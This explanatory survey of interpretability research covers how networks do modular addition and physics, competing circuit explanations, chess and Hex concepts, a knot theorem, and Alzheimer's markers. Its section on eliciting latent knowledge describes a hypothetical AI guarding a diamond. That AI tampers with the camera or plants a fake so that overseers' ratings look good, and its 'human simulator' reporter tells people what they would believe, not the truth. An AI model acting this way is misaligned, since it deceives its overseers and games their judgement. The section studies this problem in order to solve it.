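Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell two trained networks apart, with p = 59. In Model A they fixed the attention so that it treated both numbers equally, while Model B had ordinary attention, which can multiply. They first measured what share of the variation in the correct answer's score remained among pairs with the same difference a − b. The share was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B, so a − b largely determined Model A's scores, as the pizza formula implies. They also compared the effects of small changes to the two inputs' embeddings. These effects should be equal in a pizza network, which uses only the midpoint. Their similarity was 99 percent for Model A and 33 percent for Model B.

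The networks used several circles with different spacings, so one circle could compensate for another's errors. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, but Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, Model A's accuracy was 91.4 percent and Model B's was 100 percent.

With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in Model A's scores, and the clock formula explained 75 percent. Because the two formulas share a factor, the clock formula would explain about 80 percent of the variation even in a perfect pizza network. A researcher who had tested only the clock formula could have wrongly concluded that Model A used it.

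Later work disputes that these are two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined Zhong and colleagues' published networks just after the attention step, and grouped the units that responded to the same circle. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in such a group, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm implies. Points in a clock network should have stayed on the rim. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more abstract description that covers both networks. Each circle narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several circles together leave only one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only number below 12 that leaves remainder 2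 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 4 is 5.

The disc is strong evidence against the clock algorithm as Zhong and colleagues described it, but the differences they measured between the two networks still stand. Their tests show that Model B is not a pure pizza network, but they don't show that it uses the clock algorithm. A mixture of the two algorithms, or a third that nobody has named, could account for all of the results.

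### Three methods for a mass on a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, named three rivals for a problem closer to the pendulum. They trained 25 small transformers of different sizes to predict the motion of a mass on a frictionless spring. Its position x and velocity v obey

dx/dt = v
dv/dt = −ω²x

where ω determines how fast the mass oscillates. If A is the 2 × 2 matrix of coefficients in these equations, a network could predict the state after a time Δt in three ways:

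- The matrix exponential method multiplies the present state by the matrix e^(AΔt), which gives the exact answer. The new position is x cos ωΔt + (v/ω) sin ωΔt.
- The Taylor method uses only the first few terms of the series for that matrix, 1 + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + …
- The linear multistep method combines states and rates of change from several earlier times, using AΔt.

Each method relies on an intermediate quantity. Kantamneni and colleagues tested for these quantities with four criteria. A probe should be able to read the quantity, networks should predict better when the quantity is easier to read from them, it should explain most of the variation in at least one layer's activations, and changing it should change the output predictably. The table gives their main results. For the last row, they replaced a layer's activations with activations reconstructed from the quantity alone.

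| Test | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probe score | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between probe score and accuracy of predictions | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of activations explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks still better than guessing after replacement | 44% | 44% | 72% |

The matrix exponential did best on every test, but the other methods also scored fairly well, and a study that tested only one of them could have reported it as the method the network uses. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and applied the same tests. The other two methods' quantities were about as readable, and explained about as much, as in the real networks, so their scores could be by-products of the matrix exponential. Generating activations from AΔt would test whether the matrix exponential's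 score is instead the by-product.

The interventions also favor the matrix exponential, although doing better than a guess is a low standard. Its reconstructions were usually closer to the original activations, so substituting them would tend to disrupt predictions less in any network. Kantamneni and colleagues partly address this problem by changing Δt within the reconstruction and checking whether the network predicted as if the time step had changed. The matrix exponential worked best even in the network whose activations the other two methods explained best.

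The Taylor and multistep methods were also weak rivals, because they work well only for short time steps and the data included steps as long as a full oscillation. For a step of half an oscillation, a Taylor series that stops at the third power multiplies the position by −3.9, but the correct factor is −1. The networks' accurate predictions were already evidence against their using such a method.

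A stronger rival would be the exact rule

x₊ = 2x₀ cos ωΔt − x₋

which uses the last two positions and no velocity. Since cos ωΔt is one of the entries in the matrix e^(AΔt), a network that followed this rule would also pass some of the tests for the matrix exponential. Changing only the last velocity in the input would separate them: the prediction for the next position should change if the network uses the matrix exponential but stay almost the same if it uses the rule for positions.

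With friction, the evidence nearly disappeared. The highest probe score was 0.54 for the matrix exponential and 0.51 for the multistep method, and neither quantity explained more than 16 percent of the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues reported no intervention scores, and they therefore advise caution about extending their conclusion. Their fourth criterion is hard to meet even when the answer is known. In a simpler task, where networks multiplied a number by a hidden constant, changing the constant inside the network worked fully in only four of 25 networks and partly in five.

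### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Naming rivals is useful only if the tests can tell them apart, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that standard tests often can't. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler operations in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It can also check whether only the left input is 1 or only the right one is.

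The network was small enough for the researchers to search its parts exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations as a set of logical operations consistent with its activations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and swapped values between runs to look for units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

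As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match between units and an algorithm.

These counts overstate the problem for most research. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise Méloux and colleagues added, so an explanation has to pass very few tests. They also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network may really contain two copies. When they trained networks to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. Richer tasks therefore seem to help, but more than one explanation may remain. They found 3,209 working circuits in part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

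### When the mapping does the work

Tests that swap values between runs are based on causal abstraction. In this sense, a network implements an algorithm if changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. Testing this requires a mapping from activations to the algorithm's steps. Liao and Cao's interchange test used a single direction for this mapping, but the definition also allows nonlinear mappings.

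Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the mapping, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can lead to every possible output. The mapping can be thought of as an enormous lookup table that identifies both inputs from their activations, looks up the algorithm's answer after the swap, and selects activations that make the network give that answer. The mapping then contains the algorithm, and the network carries out only the last step.

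Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such mappings in practice. They tested Pythia language models on deciding which of two people receives something. A flexible nonlinear mapping matched a simple algorithm perfectly even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model they studied, with 410 million parameters, linear mappings succeeded only as the model learned the task.

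One response is to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that this restriction is plausible because later parts of a system can easily read linear information. It adds that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causally active variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. The restriction may therefore miss some real mechanisms.

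It does not remove all the false ones either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a linear mapping to make a language model appear to choose "is" or "are" according to whether the subject was a man or a woman. Suppose one activation is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman and has no effect on the verb. A second activation makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive, and it is −0.5 for both. An interchange that replaces the man's value along an equal mixture of the two activations with the woman's changes his activations from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5). The verb becomes plural because the difference in gender has shifted the second activation. In Makelov and colleagues' example the edit switched on a normally inactive unit, but here both activations are normally in use.

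The same thing happened with a feature that researchers had seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. If a model has an internal variable for the carry, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear mapping made such changes in Llama-3.1-8B. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions it used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. The model could have compensated, so they also checked where unedited sums lay in these two dimensions. Sums with and without a carry both lay in a region where the answer did not change, and only the edits moved them out of it. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject of a verb is singular or plural, the unedited sentences already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

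### Predicting edits that nobody has tried

Researchers can also require a mapping to work on cases unlike those used to find it. This test is much harder for a lookup table to pass than for a real mechanism. In Sutter and Minder's experiment, the flexible mapping worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were new. Passing such a test is not conclusive, because the false gender feature also worked on held-out test sentences.

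A stronger test is to fix the mapping, then use the proposed algorithm to predict the effects of kinds of edits that were not used to find it. For instance, a genuine carry should always change the sum of two-digit numbers by 10. *Parasite Features* found that the same information about carrying could also produce changes of other sizes, which suggests that the change of 10 came from the mapping rather than the model's arithmetic. In an orbit network, doubling, halving and reversing the force should each move the next position by a different, calculable amount. Researchers could fix the force direction with a probe, choose a layer using only the doubling, and then predict the effects of halving and reversing.

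Some rival explanations may survive every such test, and Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept several explanations that work equally well, much as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics. Kepler's and Newton's procedures, however, are interchangeable only for a single planet. If a second planet passes close by, it pulls the first off its ellipse, and only a procedure based on forces can be extended to predict the new path.

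## Checking extracted knowledge that no person had

Apart from the dark-matter formula, almost everything in the tests so far was a law or quantity that somebody could already write down. A network trained on games, mathematical data or blood samples may have learned something that no textbook contains. Researchers can still check whether it is true with evidence from outside the network, such as a proof or data from new patients, but they still need tests on the network to find out whether the network uses it.

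### Known chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. A tree search uses the network to examine possible continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) first looked for concepts that people already had. They trained linear probes for more than a hundred concepts, such as whether a player is in check or how freely the pieces can move. Some came from the scoring function of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. They probed every layer at many stages of training and compared the results with those from probes on the raw input, on the untrained network and on random labels.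 Many concepts were hard to read from the input or the untrained network but became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Because of these controls, the probes' scores are good evidence that training made the concepts readable.

Since probes cannot show use, McGrath and colleagues also related the concepts to AlphaZero's judgement, by fitting its value output with a formula:

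v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here each c is the value of a concept in the position, and each w is a fitted weight. When the concepts were the differences between the players' counts of each kind of piece, the weights came close to the conventional values of the pieces. Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which concerns how combinations of pieces work together, got almost no weight. A probe could read it from the early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, so AlphaZero probably makes little direct use of it when judging a position.

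A large weight is weaker evidence of use. Extra pieces help a player win, so any accurate estimate of the result will rise with them, however the network computes that estimate.

The probes' errors showed that what a probe reads from the network may differ slightly from the concept it is named after. Among the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score, 12 predictions were too favourable to White, and in all 12 positions White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network looks a little way ahead, while Stockfish does this in its search. They also used an unsupervised method to split the activations into components, and could not explain most of the components in the later layers. These could include concepts that people don't have, or they could be familiar concepts in an unfamiliar form.

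### Comparing probes with play in Hex

One possible check on a probe's findings is to compare them with how well the network plays. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, made this comparison with an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which two players fill cells on a board, each trying to connect their own two opposite edges. One standard pattern, the bridge, consists of two pieces that a player can connect through either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can still connect the pieces by filling the other.

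They probed for nine such concepts, using 2,500 boards for each. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information but destroyed the patterns. They then built 100 test positions per concept. In the positions for useful patterns such as the bridge, the agent lost unless it found the right replies.

By the end of training, the agent could use all the useful patterns to win, and probes could detect most of them much better than the control. The exceptions were two patterns near the edge, which were easy to detect even on the rearranged boards. Dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them, were harder to detect, and the agent still made useless moves in 25 percent of the tests.

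This agreement between probes and play is encouraging, but Lovering and colleagues did not test whether misreading a concept on a board leads to a mistake on that board. They also point out that an agent could pass every test of a useful pattern by blocking a chain that is about to win. The failures with dead cells are also ambiguous, because a wasted move doesn't change the result once a game is decided, so training may have done little to discourage such moves.

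The agent's play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did, apparently because the search found the right replies before the network had learned the patterns. A good move by the whole agent is therefore weak evidence about what its network has learned.

### New chess ideas for four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract chess concepts that people did not have. They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, so the better one would score about 61 percent against the other.

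For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with several worse ones. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations after t moves of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for those of a worse one. They looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

In practice, the inequality needs a margin, because otherwise v = 0 would satisfy it. A concept here is a direction along which the activations are higher throughout the better plan. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

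Finding such a vector proves little, because some vector will almost always satisfy all the comparisons. Each layer used has 16,384 activations, while a continuation of 30 moves gives fewer than a thousand comparisons. Evidence that a vector means anything has to come from the two filters applied afterwards.

To test whether a concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues found other positions in which the same vector separated the better plan from the worse ones. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. In the examples they present, the student learned more from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But training on the concept's positions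 also improved it more on random test positions, so part of the benefit came from generally better training material rather than from the concept.

To filter for novelty, they measured how well they could rebuild each vector from the main directions in two sets of activations, one from AlphaZero's games and one from grandmasters' games. They kept only the vectors that were always easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games, which removed another 27.1 percent. This tests novelty only in a limited sense, because both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, and a familiar idea could pass if it arises more often in AlphaZero's games than in human ones.

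Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
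| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Even if the gains were spread as evenly as these counts allow, it would be about 0.3, which puts the average gain less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven. Chance is still not a very likely explanation, but the result is much less certain than the reported standard error suggests.

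A more serious problem is that the grandmasters had no control condition, although the AI student did. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves, but consider this less likely with players who routinely search for such moves. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so they could have tested this directly by giving the players puzzles from one another's concepts. If the players had improved just as much on those puzzles, the cause would have been general practice or priming.

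Individual ideas are easier to confirm. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens the protection of Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen and still come out better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. Any strong chess program can check this line, so confirming it doesn't require trusting the extraction method.

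It is less clear that the puzzles in a set share a concept. Schut and colleagues concede that the connection between their two main examples may not be obvious. The grandmaster who studied that set went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, but he could have learned from good examples without grasping a shared concept.

The grandmasters' improvement also does not show that AlphaZero uses the vectors to choose its moves. A vector could be useful for sorting positions for teaching without influencing play. Only an intervention could settle this. In an earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) ran such a test by amplifying concept vectors inside the network. They reported it for known strategic themes but not for the new concepts.

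### A relation between two measurements of a knot

In mathematics, a proof can confirm an extracted statement more firmly than any experiment. The best-known example concerns knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops in three-dimensional space. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (*Nature*, 2021) describes the general procedure. Researchers train a network to predict one mathematical quantity from others. If it succeeds, they use attribution, which estimates how much each input affects the output, to choose which relations to investigate. Mathematicians then formulate a conjecture and try to prove it.

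For the knots, the network predicted the signature σ, a whole number related to four-dimensional geometry. Its inputs were geometric measurements of the space around the knot. Attribution identified three important inputs, which describe the shape of a torus surrounding the knot. One is a length λ, for a path along the knot, and the other two are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, for a path around it. The researchers then trained a second network on only these three numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the result decisive evidence that the three numbers contain almost all the information about the signature.

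The network did not supply a formula. As Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, tell it, machine learning revealed an unexpected nonlinear relation between σ and the real part of μ. This led them to define a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature σ. For example, a knot with λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.284 + 0.515i has a slope of −18.6 and a signature of −8, so 2σ is −16.

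A natural conjecture was that the difference between 2σ and the slope never exceeds a fixed multiple of the knot's volume (strictly, the volume of the space around it). This is false. Take three strands of a knot that run in the same direction and give them q full twists. For large q, apart from an error that stays below a fixed limit,

slope ≈ −9q and 2σ ≈ −8q

The difference therefore grows with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. Davies and colleagues proved a corrected statement, that some constant c satisfies

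|2σ − slope| < c · vol / inj³

for every knot whose surrounding space has hyperbolic geometry. Here vol is the volume and inj, the injectivity radius, measures how narrow the space becomes away from the knot. Adding twists makes inj smaller and so allows a larger difference. In practice inj is seldom very small, which means that the false conjecture would have fitted most ordinary knots well. More data of the same kind might never have exposed the error.

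The proof constructs a surface bounded by the knot and uses an older theorem to calculate the signature from it. It does not use the network, so, as *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out, nobody has to accept the network's output to justify the theorem. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argues that deep learning had only a small role even in finding the relation, since conventional statistics would probably have been enough. This is plausible because the decisive relation was visible in a plot of the signature against one of the inputs.

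The theorem also doesn't show whether the network computes the slope. The second network shows that the three numbers are enough for good predictions, but a network could combine them in many other ways. The twisted knots could be used to test this, because each additional twist lowers the signature by 4 on average but half the slope by 4.5. If a network predicts the signature by halving the slope, its predictions should therefore fall further below the correct answer with each twist. The test would have to use knots whose signatures are within the range of the training data.

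### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Biological claims cannot be formally proved, so researchers usually confirm them with tests on new patients or laboratory experiments. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, looked for signs of Alzheimer's disease in what Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, had learned. The seven-billion-parameter model was trained on human DNA sequences and methylation, a chemical modification of DNA that helps regulate genes. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that the model can help detect Alzheimer's from blood, which contains short fragments of DNA from dead cells.

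Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examined how a classifier built on Pleiades predicts Alzheimer's. Probes could read the methylation and length of a DNA fragment from the model's activations. Goodfire then split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and used attribution to estimate which ones mattered. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

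They built a simple statistical model to test whether fragment length is informative without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome and kept 11 of the 2,478 measurements. They trained the model on data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on data from 25 people in a separate study. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient above a random person without the disease. Guessing gives 0.5.

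| Measurements | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length passed its first test on new people. Neither of the two established kinds of measurement, used alone, did clearly better than guessing, even though methylation was easy to decode from Pleiades. But with only 25 people, the intervals overlap widely, so length's apparent advantage over methylation could be due to chance.

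Goodfire acknowledges a larger uncertainty about whether length tracks the disease or something about how the researchers collected the data. The test on a separate study makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The final model scored 0.51 on data about Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a model that had learned a peculiarity of the Alzheimer's samples could get the same score.

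The pilot study is too small to support the claim on Goodfire's page *Life Sciences* that this is the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The finding is better described as a promising candidate, and Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way.

Many other candidates have been checked less thoroughly. *MethConvTransformer* (2026) describes a network that detects Alzheimer's from methylation in several tissues. Attribution linked its predictions to broad processes such as immune signalling and lipid metabolism, and the paper presents these links as hypotheses for future validation. It calls the attributions biologically coherent, but broad processes involve so many genes that some would probably match a random selection too. Applying the same analysis to randomly chosen sites would show how often such matches occur by chance.

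Researchers in this field often check extracted knowledge against known biology. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) cites several studies that matched features to known pathways and marker genes. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) extracted a map of blood-cell development from a model of gene activity and turned it into a separate algorithm. Biologists already know the main stages of this process, so they can check the map against them. This check cannot confirm a new feature, and it may lead researchers to discard one because it matches nothing known.

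Whether it matters that a network uses the extracted knowledge depends on what people want to do with it. A doctor who relied on the 11 length measurements would need larger trials of them but would not need to know anything about Pleiades. A doctor who relied on the Pleiades classifier would also need to know what its predictions depend on. If they depend on fragment length, anything that changes length, including how a blood sample is handled, could change the diagnosis. Researchers could test for this by replacing some fragments in a sample with real fragments from the same region that have similar methylation but a different length. The prediction should change if the classifier relies on length. Replacing fragments with others of the same length would show how much of the change comes from the replacement itself.

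## Finding what a language model knows without labelled answers

Mathematicians could prove a relation between knot measurements that a network had picked up, and doctors can test a blood marker on new patients. Other questions have no outside check, and the model may be the only source of the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report what it knows in such cases.

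### The diamond and the two reporters

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor is a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they would rate best. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only by the footage. A sequence that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a false picture in front of the camera, would look as good to them as one that keeps the diamond safe.

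The predictor must take the tampering into account to correctly predict what the camera will show. This information about the tampering is latent knowledge. To extract it, people could add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

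Two very different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's activations that represents the diamond's location and turns it into an answer. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and predicted footage alone, and gives that as its answer.

| Is the diamond in the room? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
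|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | No | No | Yes |

The training data contain only situations like the first two, because people would label the third wrongly. If people mislabel any of the training data, the human simulator even fits the data better than the direct translator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

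Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of favouring the direct translator, and reject a method if they find even one plausible case in which it would still produce a bad reporter. For example, the training answers could come from the vault's operator, who knows about tampering that an observer would miss. But a simulator that reasons better than the observer, using only ideas that people understand, could work out what the operator did. It would fail only later, when the AI system tampers with the camera in a way that depends on physics nobody knows.

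Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, since the human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, translating "the diamond is in the room" could be more complicated than simulating a person.

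People could also compare a reporter's answers across situations. If two sequences of actions are nearly identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other, a reporter that mentions tampering only in the first is probably a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues answer that a more elaborate bad reporter could give answers that look consistent.

These counterexamples show that the methods are not guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail in practice. The two reporters also depend on different parts of the predictor's activations, so intervening on those activations might distinguish them even when they give the same answers.

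### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to avoid human answers altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on a property of truth: of a clear statement and its negation, exactly one is true. It has four steps:

1. Complete each yes-no question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
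2. Run the language model on both versions and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. This normalisation is meant to remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" themselves.
4. Train a linear probe to turn the activations into a probability that the statement is true.

The fourth step uses no labels. It makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over all pairs:

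L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its probability for the "No" version. The first term is zero when the two probabilities are consistent, meaning that they add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalises low confidence and would add 0.25 to that probe's loss.

Suppose that the two versions of the cat question have readings of 5.4 and 0.2 along the probe's direction, and that the averages for all "Yes" and "No" versions are 4.0 and 1.0. Normalisation leaves 1.4 and −0.8. The probe turns a reading z into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives p⁺ = 0.80 and p⁻ = 0.31. The loss for this pair is

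L = (0.80 − 0.69)² + 0.31² ≈ 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11

The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.75, so cats are mammals.

Reversing the probe's direction changes the probabilities to 0.20 and 0.69 and the answer to "No". The loss falls to about 0.05, because the confidence term favours low probabilities. A corrected version of that term, which takes the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, gives the original and reversed probes the same loss of 0.05. The loss therefore cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which requires known answers, although they also describe a way to choose without them.

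"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five language models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted to balance the two options, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained on labelled answers was right 83.7 percent of the time. A CCS probe trained on one dataset often worked on others with different labels, so it had learned more than which word was more often correct in its training dataset.

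When prompts to the model UnifiedQA began with questions that had wrong answers, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Burns and colleagues note that the model behaved similarly when the questions had correct answers. The unfamiliar prompt may therefore have disturbed the model's output, rather than leading it to repeat falsehoods while still representing the truth.

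### Finding Alice's opinion

The two versions of a question differ in more than their truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can get a perfect loss using any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and it is always confident, so its loss is zero, even though its answers depend only on the number of letters.

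A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. If both of a probe's probabilities are replaced with 1 minus their value wherever its answer differs from the desired one, the total corrected loss stays the same, as in the cat example. The new probe can therefore give any set of answers with the same loss as the original.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. A linear probe can use the number of letters only if the network computes a suitable combination of that number and the final word. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each pair consisted of two copies of the same review, one labelled "positive" and the other "negative".

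In the first experiment they added "Banana" to half of the prompts at random and "Shed" to the rest. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts perfectly. So did simpler methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA), used here to find the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most.

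In the second experiment, the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. "The label agrees with Alice" is true of exactly one version in each pair, so it satisfies the loss just as well as the truth does. The prompt also made her opinion unusually important by describing her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. A version of the model T5 further trained to follow instructions showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt stated her view repeatedly and emphatically.

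The third experiment comes closest to the human simulator. Alice sorted texts by topic, and the examples in the prompt showed that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but the prompt did not state her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given about companies, while still classifying other topics well. They differed from the successful probes only in their random starting values. PCA usually remained accurate.

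Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe in their second experiment may have detected Alice's belief, or just whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt. Both explanations fit the results equally well, so the experiment shows that the method missed the sentiment, but it doesn't show that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

In another experiment, which used questions about common misconceptions, adding instructions to interpret the questions literally improved accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this should not happen if the methods detect knowledge. This argument is less convincing, because Burns and colleagues had already warned that CCS can work only if the model evaluates a statement's truth when reading it, and the instructions may have caused it to do so.

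### The search as an eigenvalue problem

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) explain why CCS tends to find prominent features. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b using one term of the loss at a time. On five datasets where CCS normally did well, probes trained for consistency alone were right 60 to 70 percent of the time on average, while probes trained for confidence alone were right 81 to 100 percent of the time. A probe can be confident only if its readings are far from zero, so the confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. The prominence of the feature contributed more than the property that was supposed to identify truth, which is that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

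They replaced the loss with a simpler aim. For normalised activations x⁺ and x⁻, one version of their method looks for the direction v of length 1 that makes

Σ (v · x⁺)(v · x⁻)

as negative as possible, where the sum runs over all pairs. In the cat example, the product is 1.4 × (−0.8) = −1.12. A large negative sum means that the readings of paired statements are usually far from zero and on opposite sides of it. This is an eigenvalue problem, a standard problem in linear algebra with an exact solution, so the result does not depend on random starting values. The solution also includes a ranked list of further directions, each with a number, its eigenvalue, that measures how strongly the readings flip.

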